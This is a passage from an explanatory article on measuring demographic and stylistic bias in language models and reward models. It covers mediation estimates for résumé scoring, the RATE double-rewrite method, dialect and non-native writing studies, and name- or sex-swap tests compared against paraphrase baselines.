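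The effects through qualifications vary by occupation. Among software developers, all four text models gave men 1.4 to 2.8 points more through this path. Among construction laborers, two of the same models gave men 0.6 and 1.0 points less, and the other two showed no significant effect. An employer using one model to hire for both jobs could therefore see gaps in opposite directions.

Readers can also use the published estimates to compare the total effect with the direct effect in the 49 cases. The total effect differs from the raw gap because it leaves out the spurious part.

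| Total effect compared with estimated direct effect | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction and larger | 4 | 13 |
| Same direction and smaller | 17 | 5 |
| Opposite direction | 5 | 5 |

Taken at face value, the direct effects suggest that the total effect usually overstates direct bias by race and understates it by sex, but there is a good reason to be cautious about them.

### A direct effect with no direct path

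According to the paper's appendix, the rules for writing a résumé use the applicant's occupation, age, education, experience, name and state, but not sex or race. If we changed the sex in a female accountant's profile to male and kept her name, state, education and experience, the rules would produce the same résumé, apart from random choices such as which invented school to list. The model would give it the same score on average.

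In symbols, let w stand for the full values of the mediators and z for age and race. Then

E[Y | x₁, w, z] = E[Y | x₀, w, z]

for every w and z. The hybrids must therefore score the same on average as the women, and the natural direct effect of sex is exactly zero for any model, as it was when the whole text counted as a mediator. A penalty for women's names would belong to the proxy path. Plečko and Bareinboim treat a nonzero natural direct effect as proof of a direct response, but here the true value is zero and the estimates are not.

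Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 cases as evidence that models infer sex or race from details such as names and education, then use the inference in scoring. Models may well do this. But if a model infers sex from a name, the effect on the score still passes through the name, and the team's causal graph assigns every such path to the proxies. An effect of sex or race inferred from education would likewise belong to the qualifications.

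One possible source of the discrepancy is that the language model reads the full résumé, while the estimator uses simplified categories. Some names are too rare to analyze individually, so the team grouped them:

- A first name counts as typical of men or of women if more than 75% of the people who have it are of that sex, and as neutral otherwise. The team also sorts first names by the age group they are typical of.
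- A surname counts as Asian, Black or white if more than half of the people who have it belong to that group, and as neutral otherwise.
- The states become four regions.
- Seven levels of education become three. The middle one combines two-year associate's degrees with bachelor's degrees.

Suppose a model gives a bachelor's degree five points more than an associate's degree. In the middle education group, 80% of the women and 60% of the men have a bachelor's, and the rest have an associate's. The men score 5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 1 point less than the women on average. Because the estimator treats everyone in the group as equally educated, it counts that point as direct bias against men, although it comes from the difference in degrees.

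*Coarsening Bias from Variable Discretization in Causal Functionals* (Ou and Nabi, 2026) derives the general size of this error for a numerical mediator. Within each group, the error is approximately the slope of the score multiplied by the difference between the men's and women's average values of the mediator. The overall error is the average of these products, weighted by each group's share of women. It disappears if the score doesn't change within groups, or if men and women in the same group have the same distribution of the mediator. Using narrower groups reduces the error, but collecting more résumés doesn't.

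First names can be scored by the share of men among the people who have them. Most men whose names count as typical of women probably have names near the 75% threshold, while many women have names that almost no man has. Suppose that in this group the average share is 15% for the men's names and 2% for the women's. If a model adds one point for every ten percentage points of this share, the men score 1.3 points more than the women on average. If 90% of women have names in this group, this gap adds about 1.2 points to the estimated direct effect, all of which comes from names.

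Crude measurement of a mediator has caused similar confusion in medicine. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016), in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, discuss genetic variants that influence smoking and also seem to affect lung cancer by another route. The study that found this measured smoking by cigarettes per day. The variants don't raise the risk for people who have never smoked, so they may act entirely through aspects of smoking that the daily count misses, such as how long people smoke.

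### When names almost determine sex

Coarse groups alone don't explain the estimates well. If a model favors men's names, the part of that preference that remains within groups should also favor men, so the direct effect and the proxy effect should usually have the same sign. In the published estimates, they have opposite signs in 33 of the 49 cases. Differences in education within groups could produce some of these cases, but probably not the largest ones.

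A more likely explanation is that the data contain very few men with women's names. The estimator gives each man a weight proportional to

P(woman | w, z) / P(man | w, z)

which is the odds that someone with his recorded characteristics is a woman. If only 1% of the applicants with a certain set of characteristics are men, each of those men has to stand in for 99 women. A few unusual résumés can then decide the estimate. Zhang and colleagues warn that small probabilities in the denominator can make such estimates unstable, and they rescale the weights to reduce the problem. The estimator that Yu and colleagues write out doesn't include that step.

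An error in the scores of these hybrids would affect some paths and not others. Both S(0,0) and S(1,0) describe men with women's names. If the estimates of both are too high by e points, the formulas give

- direct effect: e points too high
- effect through proxies: e points too low
- effect through qualifications: no change
- total effect: no change

A large error would therefore look like strong direct and proxy effects that nearly cancel. The five largest direct effects of sex in résumés without photos all fit this pattern. Positive numbers favor men.

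| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications | Direct plus proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, teachers | 1.6 | 5.5 | −4.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini, accountants | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral, nurses | −1.6 | 3.4 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama, accountants | 2.3 | 3.4 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini with images, construction laborers | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

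(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The problem should be worse for sex than for race, because first names usually reveal sex while many surnames are common in several racial groups. The confidence intervals fit this. For the text models, the interval around the direct effect is typically 2.8 times as wide as the interval around the total effect for sex, but only 1.2 times as wide for race. This doesn't prove that scarce hybrids caused the errors, and coarse groups may have contributed. But if the résumés follow the published rules, the direct effects must be errors of some kind.

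Adding the direct and proxy effects gives a more believable estimate of how the models respond to names and states, because an error in the hybrids cancels out. In the 26 cases where the direct effect of sex is significant, the combined effect is no larger than about two points. It favors women in 17 cases and men in eight, and is almost exactly zero in one. Gemini's apparent five-point preference for male accountants becomes a one-point preference for women's names and states, which the men's qualifications more than offset.

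### Adding a photo

A photo creates a real direct path, because it can reveal an applicant's sex and race and isn't one of the listed mediators. Yu and colleagues used an image model to generate a portrait of each applicant and attached it to the résumé. They report that the direct effect grew noticeably in eight of 20 pairs of cases. The largest increase was in InternVL2's scoring of construction laborers, where the estimated direct effect in favor of men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points.

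Eight out of 20 is a modest result, and the direct effects without photos are unreliable. The total effects make a safer comparison, since the text of the résumés is the same with and without the photo. Adding a photo moved the total effect of gender toward men in 15 of 20 cases and the total effect of race toward applicants who weren't white in 17 of 20. Some of these shifts are tiny, but their consistency suggests that the models respond to the photos.

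The scores may reflect more than sex and race because, as the team acknowledges, the portraits can also differ in hairstyle, glasses and other details. One image model classified the portraits' sex and race as intended, but a separate tool's age estimates differed from the intended ages by 6.6 years on average. If the image generator gave men more formal haircuts, any score increase from those haircuts would count as a direct effect of sex.

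### Checking the method against known answers

Yu and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their method can recover a known bias. They suggest building models with a deliberate bias that works through names or qualifications, then checking whether the estimates match. The résumés without photos already provide one such check. The direct effect there should be zero, but the method found a significant one in 49 of 80 cases, compared with about four expected by chance.

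In another test, Zhang and colleagues applied the estimator to between 1,000 and 32,000 artificial records with known effects, and the estimates approached the true values as the number of records grew. But the mediators in their hospital application were measurements such as blood tests and vital signs, which predict a patient's race much less accurately than a first name predicts an applicant's sex, so these results don't guarantee that the estimator will work with names.

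Zhang and colleagues also warn that the effects of separate mediators can't be estimated if the mediators share a hidden cause. This may affect the split between qualifications and proxies, because the state and education in each profile come from a real person whose family income may have influenced both.

The sizes and directions of these effects may also differ in the systems that employers use at the end of 2026, because the models tested date from 2023 to 2025 and most are small or inexpensive.

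Because the team controls both the résumés and the models, it could create the hybrids instead of estimating them. It could replace a woman's first name with one drawn for a man of the same age, change nothing else and score the résumé again. This would measure the model's response to the name without needing men with women's names. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 study by Pavlopoulos that compared paired résumés in 30,384 evaluations. The study found almost no effect of gender or race under its cleanest conditions, but small effects with some combinations of model and context.

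## How far do naive comparisons and rewriting experiments disagree?

An auditor can change the name on a résumé by replacing a word or two, but changing an essay's tone, dialect or command of English while keeping its content means rewriting the whole text. Language models can do this cheaply, but they often change more than the auditor asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep the effects of these extra changes out of the estimate.

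Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score the chatbots' responses. RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, measures how features of a text such as length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment (whether the text is positive or negative) affect a reward model's scores. The results show how far a comparison of averages can be from a causal effect, but they don't show whether a model is biased against any group of people, because none of these features is a protected attribute.

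### The naive estimate

Suppose we want to know whether a reward model prefers positive film reviews. Let A be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let R(t) be the reward for text t. Then

naive estimate = average R(t) where A = 1 − average R(t) where A = 0

The naive estimate is the raw gap in scores, here between reviews of different sentiment rather than between groups with different protected attributes. Reber and colleagues describe a collection in which very negative reviews happen to contain more typos. If the reward model penalizes typos, the negative reviews get lower rewards, and the naive estimate of sentiment's effect includes that difference.

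In an invented example, a reward model gives every review 10 points, adds 1 if it is positive and subtracts 2 if it has typos. Typos appear in 60% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones. The negative reviews average 8.8 and the positive ones 10.8, so the naive estimate of sentiment's effect is 2 points, twice the true effect.

### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

We could instead ask a language model to reverse the sentiment of each review and change nothing else, then compare each original with its rewrite. But GPT-4o, which the RATE team used, nearly always corrects typos as well. In the example, rewriting a negative review as positive would raise its score by 2.2 points, while rewriting a positive review as negative would lower it by only 0.8. With equal numbers of each, the estimated effect of positive sentiment averages 1.5 points, still half a point too high.

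RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite, restoring the original sentiment, and compares the two rewrites with each other.

| Original review | Original's average | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Positive rewrite minus negative rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 8.8 | 11 (positive) | 10 (negative) | 1 |
| Positive | 10.8 | 10 (negative) | 11 (positive) | 1 |

Neither rewrite has typos, so only the effect of sentiment remains. The full procedure is:

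1. Label each text according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to reverse the attribute.
3. Have the model rewrite the result to reverse the attribute again.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences separately for texts that originally had the attribute and texts that didn't.

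The original text's own score is never used. The two averages in the last step estimate the average effect on the treated (texts that had the attribute) and the average effect on the untreated (texts that lacked it). Writing T(1) and T(0) for versions of a text that differ only in the attribute, these are

- ATT = E[R(T(1)) − R(T(0)) | A = 1]
- ATU = E[R(T(1)) − R(T(0)) | A = 0]

The overall average effect combines the effect on texts that have the attribute (the ATT) and the effect on texts that lack it (the ATU), weighted by the share of each kind of text. The two effects can differ considerably. For instance, making a short answer longer might raise its score a lot, while the length of an already long answer might matter little. Someone deciding whether to lengthen short answers would need the ATU.

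The appendix to *RATE* includes eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset, which GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. One lists the advantages of solid-state drives in rough, abbreviated notes. It scored 0.134 as written, 0.174 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened the longer version. Most of the increase remained after the shortening, presumably because GPT-4o had also tidied the notes. Across the eight answers, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average if we compare originals with first rewrites, but only 0.002 higher if we compare the two rewrites. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how much the second rewrite can change the result.

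### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are correct on average, and approach the true effects as the number of texts grows, if two main assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct typos in every rewrite or only in some, but it must do so equally often when making reviews positive and when making them negative. The second is that the reward is additive, meaning the side effects change the reward by the same amount whatever the review's sentiment.

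To see why these are enough, let a be the attribute, z the features that the rewriter leaves alone and u the features that it may change by accident. The second assumption says that the reward is g(a, z) + h(u). Write u′ for the accidental features after one rewrite and u″ for those after two. For a review that started out positive, RATE calculates

[g(1, z) + h(u″)] − [g(0, z) + h(u′)]

Under the first assumption, h(u″) and h(u′) have the same average, so they cancel, leaving g(1, z) − g(0, z), the effect of sentiment.

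Returning to the invented reward model, we can see what happens when an assumption fails:

- **The side effect depends on direction.** Suppose the rewriter also shortens a review whenever it makes it negative, and restores the length when it makes it positive. If the shorter length costs half a point, RATE reports an effect of 1.5.
- **Side effects accumulate.** Suppose each rewrite makes the text blander and costs 0.3 points, so that two rewrites cost 0.6. The estimate is then 0.7 for reviews that started out positive and 1.3 for those that started out negative. These errors cancel if there are equal numbers of each, but a researcher could mistake the difference between 0.7 and 1.3 for a real difference between the ATT and the ATU.
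- **The reward isn't additive.** Suppose typos cost two points in negative reviews and nothing in positive ones. Being positive is then worth one point in a clean review and three in a review with typos. RATE reports one point for all of them because it only ever compares clean texts.

Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that the method can work, not that it always does. To check whether the side effects cancel, they suggest making the attribute more strongly correlated with something else in the dataset. If the side effects do cancel, the estimate should stay about the same.

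### Tests with a known answer

The team ran this check on film reviews, testing whether starting with a vowel affects the reward, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and got −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also got −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero.

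Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel as the team added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

The second test used a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, and its output shouldn't depend much on length. The team selected about 9,000 reviews in different mixes. In the first mix, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply across the mixes, although the classifier never changed. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and the RATE estimate barely changed.

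A third test estimated how much helpfulness affects a reward model's scores as the team made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. Nobody knows the true effect, but the team expected it to stay the same. The naive estimate grew as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity strengthened, while RATE's estimate was much steadier.

These tests are good evidence that RATE handles typos and similar accidents. They are weaker evidence for attributes that are hard to change in a rewrite without changing the content, because the tests involve a review's first letter, which is easy to change.

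### Real reward models

When Reber and colleagues applied both methods to several leading reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. A researcher therefore couldn't correct the naive estimates by shrinking them all by the same proportion.

The difference affects what developers conclude about their models. The developers of OffsetBias, a reward model, designed it to reduce several suspected biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for long responses. RATE's estimates suggest that OffsetBias improved less on length than the naive comparison implies and may have begun to penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation.

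The true effect of an attribute on a real reward model's scores is unknown, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove that RATE is right. Confounding is a likely cause, given the earlier tests, but the two methods may also compare different amounts of the attribute. If long responses in a dataset average 300 more words than short ones, and GPT-4o adds only 100 words when it lengthens a response, RATE's estimate will be smaller than the naive one even without confounding.

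*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite on reward models and on language models acting as judges. The models preferred the longer version of a response about 60% of the time and the version formatted as a list about 90% of the time. When people chose between the same pairs, they preferred the more flattering version in about half of cases, compared with roughly 75–85% for language-model judges. For formatting, the reward models were much closer to human preferences, so a large causal effect isn't necessarily a fault.

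One of their examples also shows how hard it is to change length alone. In the short version, regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A judge who prefers the long version may be responding to the extra information. A second rewrite doesn't remove this problem, because lengthening a text tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove information.

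### Rewriting an essay "as if by" someone else

The same method is harder to apply to protected attributes. An auditor could ask a language model to rewrite a Korean speaker's English essay as if a German speaker had written it, rewrite it back, and compare the scores. But "make this German" is a vague instruction compared with "make this shorter".

The rewriter might change idioms, correct missing articles, widen the vocabulary, replace an anecdote about a school in Seoul or reorganize the argument. Each of these features could mediate the effect of the student's background on the score. If the rewriter changes only idioms, the result is close to a cue effect. If it also corrects the grammar, the result includes a difference in command of English, which a language test is supposed to measure. If it changes everything that would have been different had the student grown up in Germany, the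 result is a total effect, but then the rewrite has to match what this student would have written in that case.

So the auditor again has to decide which features count as the attribute. The rewriter then has to change those features by a realistic amount, and its side effects have to meet RATE's two assumptions. The auditor's decision matters most because RATE can cancel a side effect only if both versions contain it, and RATE can't determine whether correcting the grammar was a side effect or part of the attribute.

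Keeping everything else fixed can also produce a text that nobody would write. In one of the *RATE* examples, a reviewer calls a film the worst and says they gave it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. GPT-4o's positive rewrite calls the film the best but keeps the rating of 2. An essay that keeps its anecdote about Seoul after its writer is given a German background could be just as odd, and a grader might respond to the oddness.

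*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) gives a language model a record about a person and a new value for the protected attribute. The model then changes whatever else it predicts the attribute would affect, with no causal rules from the researchers. This version of the method works on tables of data, not essays, but the difficulty would be the same. If the model changes a woman's years of experience in one record but not in the next, the average mixes direct and total effects.

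In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make such decisions. They built a causal graph for job applicants in which gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience. To create a counterfactual, they changed the gender, recalculated the mediators from the graph's rules, and had GPT-4o write a new personal statement from the same template. They then told a language model to create its own counterfactuals by editing the original statements, keeping confounders fixed and letting mediators vary.

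The effects estimated from these edits had an error of 0.52, where zero is perfect. The best alternative, matching, used a similar existing statement with the other value of the attribute, and its error was 0.35. Both figures cover changes to all the attributes in the graph, not only gender. Toker and colleagues conclude that the edits reflected the language model's rough assumptions about what should change rather than the actual causal rules. Matching had an advantage in this test because the statements it searched came from those same rules. Nobody knows the rules for real applicants, so an auditor couldn't check the edits this way.

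### Native and non-native English

Auditors can avoid some of this by specifying the language features themselves. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Style over Substance?*, a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers. They drew on linguistic research to write detailed instructions about vocabulary, stock academic phrases and sentence structure, because simply asking for an imitation of a group's style could produce stereotypes or alter the science. Claude Opus 5 then rewrote 504 papers in two styles, one associated with native speakers and the other with non-native speakers, with no grammatical errors in either.

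The team compared the two rewrites of each paper. Each had gone through the rewriter once, so side effects couldn't accumulate as they can in RATE. None of the six reviewing models showed a significant preference. The native version got the higher score between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the non-native version.

The team also made confident and cautious versions of each paper, and all six models preferred the confident one, by ratios of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their cautious version. To check that the native and non-native rewrites differed enough for a reviewer to notice, the team told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. All three then significantly preferred the native versions.

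The rewrites weren't perfectly matched, since the native versions had 2.3 hedges (words such as "perhaps") per 1,000 words and the non-native versions had 1.5. Because cautious writing lowered scores, this difference may have hidden a small advantage for native style. It probably didn't hide a large one, because it was much smaller than the difference between the cautious versions, which had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, and the confident ones, which had 0.8. The extra hedges also may not have been a side effect, since the instructions called for a wider range of ways to qualify a claim.

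*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found a different result with real writing. Six language models rated emails with the same content by native and non-native writers of Japanese. Nothing identified the writers, but all six models rated the non-native emails lower, with the largest penalty for fluency. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different languages and tasks. Both could be right, though, because they tested different features of writing. The paper rewrites deliberately removed errors and awkwardness, which the emails presumably kept.

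### Dialect, and rewriters with habits of their own

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared 17 reward models' scores for mainstream American English and African American Vernacular English in two ways. They first used fixed rules to translate mainstream text into the dialect. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by standardized differences of 0.44 to 1.03. They then used texts written in the dialect, mostly from Twitter, that people had translated into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

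Each comparison uses the single-rewrite design, with an original set against a translation. If translation makes a text less natural, it would lower the dialect's score in the first comparison and the mainstream version's score in the second, which matches the results. Mire and colleagues offer another explanation, that reward models rarely receive social media posts without a prompt. The data are consistent with both explanations. The dialect test by Tonneau and colleagues has the same weakness, so some of the 8% reduction in OLMo2's salary advice could come from the translation.

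Translating each text back and comparing the two translations would help only if the translator made similar errors in both directions, which seems unlikely. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models favored standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. A translator with that preference would probably convert text fully into standard English but only partly into the dialect.

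Even a neutral rewrite can change the identity that a text signals. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish texts by people whose age, sex and politics were known. Classifiers trained on the original texts predicted these traits less accurately from the polished versions, and the predictions shifted toward older, male and politically liberal authors. The rewriting models were older, such as GPT-3.5, and newer ones may behave differently. If a rewriter makes every text sound slightly more male, it will exaggerate the change when the auditor asks for a man's style and weaken it when the auditor asks for a woman's. This would break RATE's first assumption for the attribute under study.

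Researchers usually check a rewrite by measuring how similar its meaning is to the original's, but this can miss changes that affect the score. In the study of scientific papers, every type of rewrite had a similarity of at least 0.997 out of 1, including the cautious versions that reviewers marked down.

Discarding rewrites that change the meaning of the original can also skew which cases an experiment tests. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes an audit of a model that grades customer-service calls. The auditors altered the transcripts to signal different groups and kept only the versions that preserved the meaning. A transcript is more likely to fail this check when the agent's background is closely tied to what the agent says, so the audit may leave out the cases where identity and content are hardest to separate.

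## Does changing only a name or pronoun isolate the attribute?

In an edit test, the auditor takes one text, changes the identity cue, leaves every other word alone and has the model score both versions. Write t for the unchanged words, c₁ and c₀ for the two cues (say, a man's name and a woman's) and f for the model's score. Over n texts,

cue effect = (1/n) × Σ [f(tᵢ, c₁) − f(tᵢ, c₀)]

An auditor can change a name without rewriting the whole text, and so doesn't need the double rewriting that RATE uses to cancel side effects.

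In real applications, names are correlated with careers. An edit test pairs every career once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so the two groups have identical experience, education and age. The gap in the hospital example was Δ = α + γβ + δd, where β was the difference in experience caused by sex and d was the difference in the confounder. The edit makes both differences zero and leaves only α. Unlike statistical adjustment, it doesn't require the auditor to record the confounders or even know what they are.

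Changing a name or pronoun also changes the wording, and language models react to wording. If a score drops by three points when "he" becomes "she", the model may be responding to the person's sex, or replacing any word might change the score by about as much.

### Swapping the sex and rewording a sentence

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this instability with 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Each describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis. The team kept only questions where the patient's sex shouldn't matter, then swapped every gendered word. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time.

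When the team reworded one sentence in each question without changing the patient's sex, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between this rate and the earlier one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the earlier rate does not by itself show that a patient's sex alters about one diagnosis in seven.

By contrast, a larger model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the rewording. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred. This model was about half as sensitive as the smaller one to either kind of edit, which makes a small response to sex easier to detect.

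Yang and colleagues describe every such edit as a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute and the wording. An auditor who ascribes the whole change in the model's output to the attribute assumes that every way of expressing it would have the same effect. Epidemiologists call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance. The assumption is doubtful for race, since names and dialects that signal the same group can move a model's answers in opposite directions.

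### Matching the size of the edit

A fair comparison requires a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the swap does. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reword medical descriptions to different degrees and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage their condition at home when the rewording changed 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and 14% when it changed 60% of the tokens. A swap's effect would therefore look too small next to a much larger rewording and too large next to a much smaller one.

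The team therefore measured what share of the tokens each swap changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share. The program reported the paraphrase's measured share to GPT-5.2, which had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the swap's share. If it never did, the team kept the closest attempt that didn't overshoot. In one description, a 28-year-old woman reports that her arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her sex changes one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

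### Flip rates have no direction

The 14.9% and 14.1% figures are flip rates, the share of texts for which the model's answer changes. A flip rate counts changes in a woman's favor and changes against her equally. In a hypothetical example, an auditor replaces the men's names on 1,000 résumés with women's names, and two models decide whom to invite for an interview.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
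| Interviews lost after the change | 70 | 10 |
| Interviews gained after the change | 70 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 14% | 1% |
| Net change for women | 0 | −10 |

Model A is erratic but doesn't favor either sex overall. Model B takes one point off every résumé with a woman's name, which changes the decision only for the ten applicants just above the cutoff. An auditor who ranks the models by flip rate will conclude that A is the more biased one. (Opposite biases could still cancel within model A's total. To check, the auditor could repeat the test with other names and see whether the same résumés keep changing in the same direction.)

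Yang and colleagues compared several measures of change:

- **Flip rate** records only whether the answer changed. If the chance of a "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate will usually miss the change.
- **Mutual information and the phi coefficient** measure how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the edited ones. They also use only the final answers.
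- **Jensen–Shannon divergence and Kullback–Leibler divergence** compare the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02.
- **A regression coefficient** estimates how far the edit moves the model toward a particular answer. It is the only measure on this list that shows whom the edit helps.

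For the two divergences, the team calculated a difference for each text,

Dᵢ = divergence(original, swap) − divergence(original, paraphrase)

and used a paired t-test to check whether its average was above zero. Comparing the two edits of the same text removes differences between easy and hard cases. Flip rate, mutual information and phi give one value for the whole dataset, so there the team used a bootstrap. It drew a new set of texts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between swap and paraphrase. After 1,000 such draws, the p-value for the flip rate is the share of draws in which the swap changed no more answers than the paraphrase.

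Two checks suggest the procedure works. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's sex changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than a paraphrase did. Raising the patient's age by one year, which shouldn't affect the answer, had almost no detectable effect. In simulations, the two divergences detected moderate effects that flip rate, mutual information and phi nearly always missed.

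### Medical advice and pain treatment

The team applied the procedure to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 medical descriptions, some based on questions that patients posted online. For each one, the task is to determine whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The MedPerturb paper had reported that sex and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts.

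Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models with four edits: swapping the patient's sex, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations. With three questions and five measures, this made 120 tests. That many tests will produce some significant results by chance, so they required a p-value below about 0.004 instead of 0.05. Only five tests met this threshold. All five involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved swapping or removing the patient's sex.

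Repeating an unchanged prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. The team also ran each prompt ten times, and the edits changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two in which the team swapped the patient's sex. In 12 of the 14, including those two, the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of paraphrasing. The two checks use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

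Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, had provided evidence that GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, denied pain treatment more often to patients of some races, particularly Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared every pair of eight groups defined by race and sex, and five of the 28 comparisons were significant after correction. In three of those five, the estimated chance of denial was two to three percentage points higher for Asian men. But paraphrasing also produced a significant shift in 18 of the 28 comparisons, including four of those five.

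That makes the original finding less secure but doesn't refute it. Changing the race and paraphrasing the text can both have real effects, so a significant effect of paraphrasing doesn't show that the racial difference came from wording. Comparing the two shifts directly is more informative. When the team did this for Asian and white men, the difference disappeared for GPT-2 Large. The team also found no significant racial effect in two newer models.

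### A large effect that failed the test and a small one that passed

DiscrimEval contains 70 scenarios in which a model must make a yes-or-no decision about a person. Yang and colleagues compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that each differed from his in race, gender or age. With Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, a shift that would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 profiles produced a significantly larger change than a paraphrase of the same length.

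None of the five measures in the test records the direction of a change, so it is easy to read too much into this result. Suppose a paraphrase raises half the scores by three points and lowers the other half by three. Changing the race causes the same random movement but also takes one point off every score, so half rise by two points and half fall by four. The average size of the change is three points in both cases, but changing the race lowers the average score by one point, while the paraphrase leaves it unchanged. The divergences give extra weight to large changes, so they would differ slightly between the two cases, but confirming that difference could take many more than 70 scenarios.

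The test therefore shows that race didn't change Llama's answers by detectably more than rewording did. It doesn't show that the shift of 1.00 was an accident of wording. All four nonwhite profiles moved the larger model toward "yes", by between 0.69 and 1.00. This agreement doesn't rule out an accident, because all four comparisons use the same scenarios about a white man, and an oddity in how the model responded to those would push all four in the same direction. Comparing the average shift toward "yes" after each kind of edit would help to distinguish an effect of race from an accident of wording.

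The team did measure direction with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gendered words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. Random variation would almost never produce such a consistent shift.

This half-unit shift in the log-odds had little effect on the flip rate. For the larger model, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the model classified most people clearly as professors or nurses, and half a unit didn't change the result. A shift this small would matter mainly in close cases, or if an employer used the model to rank people with very similar records.

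### What a null result leaves open

The main objection to the paraphrase baseline is that paraphrases can change meaning. A "fairly intense ache" may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, so a model that becomes more cautious is responding to a difference in the symptom. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test too strict, because the effect of the patient's sex must exceed the effects of real changes in content as well as incidental changes in wording. They also point out that their medical datasets are small. A nonsignificant result means the effect was indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing in those data, and a larger study might distinguish them.

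The baseline is a good way for an auditor to find out whether a model is especially sensitive to sex, but not whether it discriminates. An employer couldn't excuse a two-point penalty for women's names by showing that synonyms also move scores by two points, because the synonyms would raise some women's scores and lower others', while the penalty would lower them all.

Auditors who want to measure a consistent penalty can average the signed changes over many texts, but they also need many names. Suppose each name has an effect on the score that is unrelated to sex, and these effects have a standard deviation of two points. With one man's name and one woman's name, the measured difference will typically be off by 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, even with a million résumés. With 20 names for each sex, the typical error falls to 2 × √(2/20), or about 0.6 points.

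Computing the two divergences requires the probabilities behind the model's answers, which some companies don't provide for their closed models. The auditor can instead run each prompt many times and count the answers, but this costs more.

### Placebo edits

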